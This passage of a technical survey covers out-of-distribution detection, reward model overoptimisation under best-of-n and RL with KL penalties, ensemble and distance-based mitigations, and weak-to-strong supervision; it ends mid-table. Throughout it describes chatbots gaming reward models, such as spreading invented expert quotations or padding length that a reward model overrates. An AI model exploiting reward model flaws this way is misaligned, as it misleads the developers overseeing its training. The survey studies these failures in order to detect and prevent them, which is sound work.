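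Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when the right answers do not change. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) and its extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), study detectors trained only on familiar cases. Under their definition, detection is learnable if some training method gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the number of familiar examples grows, whatever the unfamiliar cases are.

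"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that no method can learn from familiar examples alone to detect unfamiliar cases for every possible combination of the two. If the groups overlap, so that the same input can come from either, the best decision depends on how common that input is in each, and the familiar examples contain no information about the unfamiliar group. Detection can fail even without overlap if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the detector has limited flexibility, as ordinary neural networks do. Such a detector can't draw a boundary tight enough to exclude every place where unfamiliar cases might appear.

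In the narrower setting where there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and features are bounded, detecting unfamiliar cases is learnable exactly when one detector can come close to the best possible performance on the familiar cases and on every allowed kind of unfamiliar case. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should design different detectors for different situations rather than expect one to work everywhere.

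*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) argues that these results are too pessimistic, because detection often works reasonably well in practice. The paper uses a weaker standard that lets the amount of data needed vary from problem to problem, which makes detection learnable in several of the cases that were impossible under the stricter standard. An operator may still not know how much data a particular problem needs.

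## Reward models under optimisation pressure

A reward model leaves its validated domain in ordinary use, because the chatbot trained on its scores produces more of whatever scores highly, including responses the reward model overrates.

Held-out tests give little warning of this. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's answers contain an invented expert quotation, and that a reward model always scores these answers above the rest. Only about 2% of random test pairs include such an answer, so the flaw lowers measured accuracy by at most two percentage points. A developer then uses best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers to each prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If any of the n answers contains an invented quotation, the developer will keep one that does. The chance of this is 15% with 16 answers and 92% with 256.

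In this example, the reward model still scores only the kinds of answer that occurred in its tests, although in new proportions. Training can also introduce new kinds of answer, because it changes the chatbot until it writes answers it would almost never have written before.

### From preference data to a trained chatbot

In the usual procedure, as Liu and colleagues describe it, developers start with a language model fine-tuned on good example answers. This base model writes two answers to each of many prompts, people choose between them, and the developers fit a reward model to those choices. They then train a copy of the base model by reinforcement learning. The copy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the copy, in a cycle that repeats over many thousands of answers. The most common algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), makes answers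 that scored better than expected slightly more likely and other answers slightly less likely.

People judged only the base model's answers, but the copy differs from the base model after its first update. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses this as a shift in the reward model's inputs. It shows that a reward model fitted to the base model's answers is generally not the best available for the trained chatbot's answers, even with unlimited preference data. No reward model can match human preferences everywhere, so fitting favours accuracy on answers the base model often gives over accuracy on other answers.

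### KL divergence and best-of-n

Researchers measure how far a chatbot has moved from its base model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the base model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the trained chatbot gives it with probability $\pi(y)$, then for one prompt

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The logarithm measures how much more likely an answer has become, and the formula averages it over the trained chatbot's answers. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

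For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on $n$. Let $u$ be the share of the base model's answers that a given answer outscores. For a random answer, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of $n$, an answer with rank $u$ is $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely as before, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$. The divergence is therefore

$$\log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

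For $n = 16$, that is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. Strictly, the formula gives an upper bound, because a model can write the same answer twice (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, *Helping or Herding?*, 2023). The table applies the formula to the invented-quotations example.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | Chosen answers with an invented quotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
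| 4 | 0.64 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 92% |

In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty of $\tau$ points for each nat of KL divergence from the original chatbot. The chatbot with the highest penalised score gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$, where $\pi_0(y)$ is the original chatbot's probability of giving that answer and $r(y)$ is the reward model's score. Suppose the original chatbot includes an invented quotation in 1% of its answers, and the quotation adds 3 points to an otherwise equal answer. After optimisation, the rate rises to 17% if $\tau$ is 1, and to 80% if $\tau$ is 0.5. An equally rare but real improvement worth 3 points would spread in the same way, because the penalty depends on how much the chatbot's answers change and not on whether they get better.

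### Where real quality peaks

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used 90,000 of those pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, the gold score at first rose with the proxy score and later fell.

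*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) optimises against a proxy reward model and scores the results with a separate "gold" reward model that stands in for human judgement. It fits a curve to the gold score as a function of $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence of the optimised policy from the initial one. The curve is $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ for best-of-$n$ sampling and $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ for reinforcement learning, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted separately for each method. The constant $\alpha$ reflects how much quality improves at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha / (2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

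| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ |
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Whole gain lost by | 4 times the peak's KL | 7.4 times the peak's KL |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it with $n$ up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

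Gao and colleagues separate two reasons why a proxy reward model's high scores can overstate quality. The first is luck, which contributes to any high score. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then on average only half of each extra point reflects higher quality. Expected quality still rises with the score, so this kind of noise cannot by itself make quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the proxy's training distribution, where the proxy is extrapolating. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped improving the answers.

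The KL penalty did not help much in these experiments. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without it, so the penalty acted like stopping training earlier. This result may depend on the training settings. A developer also cannot transfer a safe divergence from best-of-n to reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL divergence for the same improvement.

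Later work found the same pattern in methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, so doing without an explicit reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured quality by whether answers were correct, so it did not need a gold model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and an open reward model chose among them. On school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On a set of varied reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, with the reward model choosing wrong answers far more often than chance would have.

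A developer who can't see real quality also can't see the peak, so it would help to predict it from the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, then with $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$,

$$\text{gain} \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

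Here $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, a larger $K$ no longer raises the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better answers. The paper concludes that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, this means $n$ can grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit only from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$.

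The experiments tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, choosing from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. Results were similar when simulated disagreement changed about a third of the labels. The theory limits how high quality can rise but does not predict how far it falls afterwards, and the experiments chose or reweighted existing answers without training a chatbot.

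### When a few errors are extreme

A KL penalty limits how far the chatbot moves on average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. The condition is that the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$.

Suppose the chance that a reward model overrates a base model's answer by more than $t$ points is $1/t^3$. The base model then gives an answer overrated by more than 1,000 points once in a billion times. A trained chatbot that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base model, scores about 15 points higher on average, yet its KL divergence from the base model is only 0.15 nats. If it instead gives answers overrated by more than 100,000 points 0.01% of the time, its average score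 still rises by about 15 points, but the divergence falls to 0.0024 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, a rise of 15 points would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

Kwa and colleagues show in general that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can get an arbitrarily high score while barely diverging from the base model and being no more useful. This doesn't mean that training will find such a chatbot. If the errors and the true quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty on divergence leads to better and better answers.

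Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would overrate. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. However, they think that a reward model's errors are probably not independent of true quality in practice, and that future reward models could have heavier tails.

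Developers can prevent this particular failure by capping the score or by using a different measure of divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes Rényi divergence, which counts large increases in probability more heavily. At order 2, it is $\log \sum_y \pi(y)^2/\pi_0(y)$, which gives 11.5 and 16.1 nats for the two chatbots in the example, so the more extreme one now has the higher divergence. The paper proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average score bounded for a broad class of tails.

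Penalising either divergence in effect treats the base model's usual answers as the domain. The penalty will miss a bad answer that the base model already gives fairly often, because making that answer somewhat more common raises the penalty only slightly.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also look for disagreement among several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points. They combined the models' scores in three ways: taking the mean, taking the minimum, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. This table uses invented scores and a multiple of one half.

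| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − ½ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Bad, overrated by four models | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, −2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 3.0, 2.9, 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The minimum and variance rules rank the good answer above the first bad one, but the mean does not. All three rules rank the second bad answer above the good one.

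Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and, in some tests, mislabelled a quarter of the pairs to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, the minimum and variance rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean rule did when labels were noisy. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% without noise and 75% with it. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and variance rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

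Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from human raters. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models for a task had nearly identical accuracy on held-out data. But two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 answers was best.

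Reward model ensembles were more useful when their members came from different pretraining runs. In one summarising task, summaries chosen using such an ensemble beat the base model's summaries 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and averaged 85.3% for a single reward model.

But Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that every reward model in an ensemble shared. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After training against an ensemble, about half of the chatbot's answers did. Summaries doubled in length when the chatbot trained on preferences about summaries, but became short and left out numbers when it trained for factual accuracy.

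The reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree strongly near the boundary between good and bad answers, but too little far from the training data, where they may all extrapolate in the same direction. This may also explain why Coste and colleagues found more favourable results. Random mislabelling makes each reward model err somewhat differently, and an ensemble can catch errors that its members don't share.

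Training on pairs determines only the differences between a reward model's scores, so the minimum across several models may just come from whichever model scores everything lower. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a training term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

An ensemble of reward models in effect treats the domain as the answers on which its members agree. If raters never noticed that some quotations were invented, every member may have learned to reward invented quotations, and adding members won't help.

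### One formula for pessimism

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three ways of combining scores are approximations or limits of one formula. They imagine an adversary who shifts weight towards the members with the lowest scores but must pay $\tau$ points for each nat of KL divergence from equal weights. With $k$ members, the adversary's best choice gives the score

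$$\tilde{r} = -\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-r_i/\tau}\right)$$

When $\tau$ is very large, the adversary can hardly change the weights, and the result is the mean. When $\tau$ is close to zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$. These are the results for the answer that four models scored at 3 and one at −2:

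| $\tau$ | Exact formula | Mean − variance/2$\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −18.00 |

In the last row, the variance rule gives a score far below that of any member. The rule assumes a symmetrical distribution, but one outlier among five members makes the distribution asymmetrical. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to single low scores. With five members, however, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

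They suggest using the same $\tau$ as in the KL penalty, so that developers have one setting to choose instead of two, though they add that the two could reasonably differ. The argument is purely theoretical and assumes that the spread of scores reflects the reward model's actual uncertainty. The formula also cannot detect an error that all members share. If every member gives a bad answer 3 points, the result is 3 for any value of $\tau$.

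### Reweighting old preferences

Instead of lowering doubtful scores, Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model for the answers the chatbot now gives. They do this without new labels by giving more weight to old pairs that the current chatbot would be more likely to write. The weight of a pair with answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1)\,\pi(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_1)\,\pi_0(y_2)}$$

If one answer has become three times as likely and the other twice as likely, the pair counts six times as much. This weighting would help with the invented quotations if the raters had marked them down. A flaw that affects 1% of answers might have little effect on the original fit, but the weighted fit would count those pairs more as the flaw spread.

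The researchers retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training answers. At each retraining, they also moved the reference point of the KL penalty from the base model to the current chatbot, since the reward model should now be accurate there. A gold model compared the chatbots' answers with reference answers, with these win rates:

| Task and language model | Base model | Ordinary PPO | Retrained once | Retrained twice |
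|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. The raw weights vary enormously, so the method raises them to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. Ratios for whole answers can be much larger than a million, because they multiply over every token. In a separate single run on summaries, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the KL reference point, with no change to the reward model, raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two, so about two thirds of the improvement after two retrainings came from moving the reference point.

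This method treats the old preference data as the domain and tries to shift the reward model's accuracy within it toward the chatbot's new answers. Like any reweighting, it can't help with a kind of answer that never appeared in those data, and it keeps any mistakes the raters made. In theory, the weighted fit approaches the best reward model for the new answers as the data grow. But Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that is proportional to the largest weight, so it becomes very loose once the chatbot has moved far from the base model. The method also requires knowing how likely the base model was to write every answer in the data, which rules out much preference data from other sources.

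### Penalising distance and prediction error

Two recent methods add a domain check to the reward itself. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) first train a reward model with an information bottleneck. The model must compress each answer into a small set of features that predict which answer people prefer and carry as little other information about the text as possible. This should remove features that happen to accompany good answers in the training data but don't make those answers good.

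The method then compares the trained chatbot's answers with the base model's in this compressed space. Across four language models and 15 data sets, high-scoring but poor-quality answers, as identified with GPT-4, were clear outliers. During training, the method therefore subtracts a penalty from each answer's reward, based on the answer's Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the base model's answers.

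The same distance can be used as a warning during training. If the base model's features follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that an answer from the base model would be at least that far out. The method flags answers for which this probability is below a threshold such as 1%. About 1% of the base model's answers should then be flagged, so a much higher share during training is a reason to stop early. Miao and colleagues call the flagged share the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability.

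The domain here is the region of the compressed space that the base model's answers occupy. A bad answer can fall inside that region if the compression has discarded what is wrong with it. If raters never checked quotations, their preferences didn't depend on whether a quotation was real, so predicting those preferences doesn't require the bottleneck to keep that information. A real quotation and an invented one could then be mapped to the same point.

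Yu and colleagues measure novelty by prediction error and call their method "caution". They take the features in one of the reward model's hidden layers and train a small second network to reproduce them, using only ordinary answers from the base model. The second network should do well on answers like those and badly on unusual ones. For best-of-n, they choose the answer with the highest value of

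$$r(y) - \lambda \,\lVert \text{predicted features} - \text{actual features} \rVert^2$$

The second network trained only on answers to school maths problems. The table gives peak accuracy and, after the arrow, accuracy with 512 answers.

| Method of choosing | School maths | Competition maths | Varied reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
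| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline in school maths and roughly half of it in varied reasoning. But on the two less familiar sets of problems, picking the most typical answer without using the reward model worked best. Part of the penalty's benefit there seems to come from giving a poor reward model less influence. The choice of features also matters. In a separate test on school maths with various penalty weights, reproducing a random network's features instead of the reward model's never gave more than 74.9% accuracy with 512 answers, compared with 81.0% for the main method.

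For this method, the domain is the set of answers whose features the second network can reproduce. A common mistake will get through because the network saw many answers like it in training. The invented quotations in 1% of the base model's answers might also receive only a small penalty. Some strange answers could get through too if they are so simple or repetitive that their features are easy to predict.

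### Answers that are new and good

These precautions also penalise some improvements. Training is meant to produce better answers than the base model's, and some of those will be unlike anything the base model writes. Suppose a chatbot learns to check its own arithmetic, which the base model never did. The reward model rightly gives a checked answer 2 points and an ordinary one 1 point. If the penalties for novelty are 1.5 and 0.1 respectively, the checked answer ends up with 0.5 points and the ordinary one with 0.9.

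Coste and colleagues needed a large KL penalty when they used a single reward model, and the penalty reduced quality. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, much of the improvement came from moving the reference point away from the base model. Yu and colleagues similarly criticise methods that keep the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the base model's, because these methods also block better answers that are only slightly unusual.

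Pessimism still did better in most of the tests. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the penalty raised even the peak accuracy on all three sets of problems, so rejecting bad answers helped more than rejecting good ones hurt. But the answers in those tests all came from the base model, and typical answers did well. Such tests can't measure how much pessimism would hurt if the best answer were one the base model would almost never write.

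Hahami and colleagues also derive a version of their formula without the adversary, in which uncertainty raises the score. For normally distributed scores with a variance of 1 and $\tau = 1$, this version adds half a point and the pessimistic version subtracts half a point. The mathematics therefore doesn't settle which version to use, and the case for pessimism depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Rejecting a good new answer loses one possible improvement, whereas rewarding a bad one makes the chatbot more likely to give it again.

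Ensembles and distance penalties fail in different ways. If every model in an ensemble correctly scores a new answer higher for checking its arithmetic, the answer keeps its full score, but so does any bad answer that every model scores too high. A distance penalty can lower the bad answer's score if the answer is unusual enough, but it also lowers the score of the answer that checks its arithmetic. Neither method can establish whether a high score is right for a new answer far from the old data, so developers need someone to judge the answer itself.

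## Weak supervisors labelling unfamiliar or harder tasks

The person or model that judges a new kind of answer may be less capable than the model that wrote it. Researchers study this situation with an experiment in four steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label new examples.
3. Train a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
4. Train another copy of the student on correct labels for the same examples, to find the ceiling.

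If the student ends up more accurate than its supervisor, researchers speak of weak-to-strong generalisation. They measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of cases and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 10/20, or 0.5. A student that reaches 55% has a PGR of −5/20, or −0.25, and the developer would have done better to use the supervisor's own answers.

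A developer who had to rely on a weak supervisor could not calculate the PGR, because measuring the ceiling requires correct labels. Researchers measure the PGR on tasks with known answers, and applying the result to other tasks is itself extrapolation.

Burns and colleagues introduced this experiment in 2023. Their GPT-4-level student recovered a substantial fraction of the gap using only labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor, according to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026).

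A student model can outperform its supervisor if the supervisor's mistakes follow no pattern. If a supervisor marks a random tenth of correct solutions as wrong, a student that learns the general difference between correct and incorrect solutions will not reproduce those mistakes. But if the supervisor marks every solution containing a negative number as wrong, the student can learn that rule too. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) reports that Burns and colleagues had to stop training early to prevent the student from overfitting to its supervisor.

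### Supervisors on unfamiliar data

In the 2023 experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) used a supervisor to label data unlike its training data. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image network trained on ordinary photographs. It labelled photographs degraded by one of 19 corruptions, such as fog, frost or digital noise. A stronger student network trained on those labels and was then tested on more photographs with the same corruption.

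Without any corruption, the PGR was 74%. Averaging the results of two versions of the experiment gave a negative PGR on 11 of the 19 corruptions. The PGR was negative on six corruptions in the version that used AlexNet as published, and on 14 in the version that used five copies of AlexNet with a retrained final layer.

The student never fell more than two percentage points below its supervisor, but it missed almost all of the possible improvement. On photographs blurred as if by frosted glass, the retrained supervisors were right 9.6% of the time and the student 7.8%, while the ceiling was 31.8%.

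Jeon and colleagues also tested less artificial shifts. Supervisors labelled wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from a new hospital, satellite images from a different period and Amazon reviews by new reviewers. Another supervisor, trained on Indian medical exam questions, answered American ones.

Two further tests used preferences. Small reward models that had learned which answers were more helpful had to choose the less harmful of two answers, and a student trained on their choices. Others went from judging summaries to judging how human-like a chatbot sounded. The scores for these two tests show how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to those from before this training. The table also includes RAVEN, the researchers' own method, with three supervisors. (PGRs can differ slightly from the ratios of the averages shown.)

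| Task | Supervisor | Student, ordinary method | Student, RAVEN | Ceiling | PGR, ordinary → RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, no shift | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 74.5% | 61% → 66% |
| Wildlife | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% | 4% → 16% |
| Tissue slides | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% | 2% → 21% |
| Satellite images | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% | −1% → 10% |
| Amazon reviews | 66.3% | 67.7% | 70.2% | 70.8% | 30% → 86% |
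| Medical exams | 25.7% | 27.6% | 27.7% | 36.4% | 18% → 19% |
| Helpful to harmless | 59.8% | 61.4% | 64.0% | 67.0% | 22% → 59% |
| Summaries to human-like chat | 57.5% | 67.9% | 70.4% | 83.0% | 41% → 50% |

The damage is clearest for images. For preferences about harm, the ordinary method's PGR was almost the same without a shift (23%) as with one, but the comparison isn't fair because the students in the shifted test had three times as many training examples.

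A high PGR can also correspond to a tiny gain. With a smaller student in the medical test, RAVEN's PGR was 43%, but the supervisor scored 25.7% and the ceiling was 27.6%, so RAVEN gained less than one percentage point. The supervisor's score was also close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

### How RAVEN chooses among supervisors

RAVEN uses several supervisors, which in the main experiments had the same design and training data but different random starting points. On familiar data, their accuracies were within about two points of a common value. On wildlife photographs from new locations, the standard deviation of their accuracies was 6.6 points. Ordinary validation could not have shown which supervisor would cope best, so RAVEN works this out while the student trains:

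1. It finds the examples on which all the supervisors agree and trains the student on these first, giving each supervisor equal weight.
2. It then uses all the examples. The label for each is a weighted average of the supervisors' predictions.
3. After each batch, it moves the student's predictions towards the labels. It also moves weight towards the supervisors whose predictions best match the student's.

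If each supervisor is very confident in its answers, adjusting the weights amounts to minimising

$$\sum_i \theta_i C_i, \qquad C_i = \text{average of } -\log(\text{student's probability for supervisor } i\text{'s answer})$$

where the weights $\theta_i$ add up to 1. Suppose the student gives supervisor A's answers a probability of 0.8 and supervisor B's a probability of 0.5. Their costs are 0.22 and 0.69, so weight moves from B to A.

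In most runs, RAVEN ended up giving the most weight to the best supervisor, although it never used a correct label. On the shifted image tasks, Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN raised PGR from 10.4% with an equal-weight average of the supervisors to 16.1%, a 55% relative improvement, and raised accuracy by about two points. Much of its advantage over a single supervisor, which had a PGR of 1.8%, comes from plain averaging.

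The researchers' explanation of why RAVEN works assumes that the supervisors' combined answer is usually close to the best supervisor's. That closeness is little help if no supervisor is reliable. On frost and glass blur, where the supervisors were right only about a tenth of the time, RAVEN's PGR was still negative. One good supervisor among several bad ones may not be enough either, because the bad ones can outvote it before the weights adjust. The supervisors' accuracies differed more in the runs where RAVEN failed to pick the best supervisor than in the runs where it succeeded, so it tended to fail when the choice mattered more.

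RAVEN's first step also assumes that agreement marks easy cases, but models with similar training often share mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models matched all 84 of another judge's confident errors. If three supervisors all label cows on beaches as camels, RAVEN will train the student on this mistake first, then favour whichever supervisor repeats it most consistently.

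In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) compared choosing labels by agreement with choosing them by a trust function, a small network that predicts from a supervisor's internal activations whether its answer is right. They trained this network on one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, applied it to other sets, and trained students only on the labels it rated highest. Each method in the table selected the same number of labels.

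| Labels used for training | Qwen3-14B student | OLMo2-13B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Weak labels, chosen at random | 86.0% | 74.7% |
| Weak labels on which two supervisors agreed | 85.1% | 76.7% |
| Weak labels chosen by the trust function | 87.1% | 80.9% |
| Correct labels | 87.0% | 81.2% |

Choosing labels by agreement helped the OLMo2 student but was slightly worse than random choice for the Qwen3 student. The trust function's labels were about as good as correct ones for both students. However, the trust function became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles, so trust functions have a validated domain too. One trained on chess mostly kept labels for the easier puzzles.

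### Hard problems that look familiar

A problem that is far too hard for the supervisor may still pass a distance check, because its wording and topic resemble those of tested problems. For example, finding positive whole numbers that satisfy $x^2 + y^2 = z^2$ is easy, but proving that none satisfy $x^3 + y^3 = z^3$ takes far more advanced mathematics.

A developer could keep the supervisor inside its validated domain by having it label only easy problems. The student must then extrapolate to hard ones, which is called easy-to-hard generalisation. Results from 2024 were encouraging. Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard problems as models trained on hard data. Sun and colleagues found that reward models could generalise from easy to hard problems even where ordinary fine-tuning might not.

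Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, obtained less encouraging results with a finer measure of difficulty. They collected the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions and fitted a formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{model answers correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $\beta$ is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it, and one whose ability is 2 higher has an 88% chance. (This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question in place of the second answer.)

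Kordi and colleagues sorted each set of questions into ten levels of difficulty, then fine-tuned models on correct answers from one level and tested them on the other nine. Models improved most on neighbouring levels and less as the gap in difficulty widened, and some ended up worse than before training. The gains also varied between question sets. On one set of school maths problems, Qwen models generalised moderately well from level to level, but Llama models mostly did not.

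The training method may explain part of the disagreement with earlier work, since Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy planning problems improved performance on harder ones with every method except ordinary fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning worked best. But gains were close to zero or negative when the same procedure appeared in a different representation. Training on a mixture of difficulties may be safer. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), student models trained on only very easy or only very hard maths problems generally did worse than those trained on a varied set.

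People's ideas of difficulty did not reliably predict which problems were hard for models. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models in one set of maths problems and −0.08 in another. Earlier in the report, the sample declaration for an algebra supervisor limited the supervisor's use to problems for ages 12 to 16 and solutions of at most 15 steps. A problem could meet both limits and still be much harder for the supervisor than any problem it was tested on.

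### When a judge cannot solve the problem

Suppose a judge marks answers to 100 questions by comparing them with its own, 70 of which are right. A weaker model gets 50 of those 70 questions right and none of the other 30. A stronger model gets all 70 right, plus 20 of the 30 the judge gets wrong. When a model and the judge are both wrong on a question, they give the same wrong answer 70% of the time.

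| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
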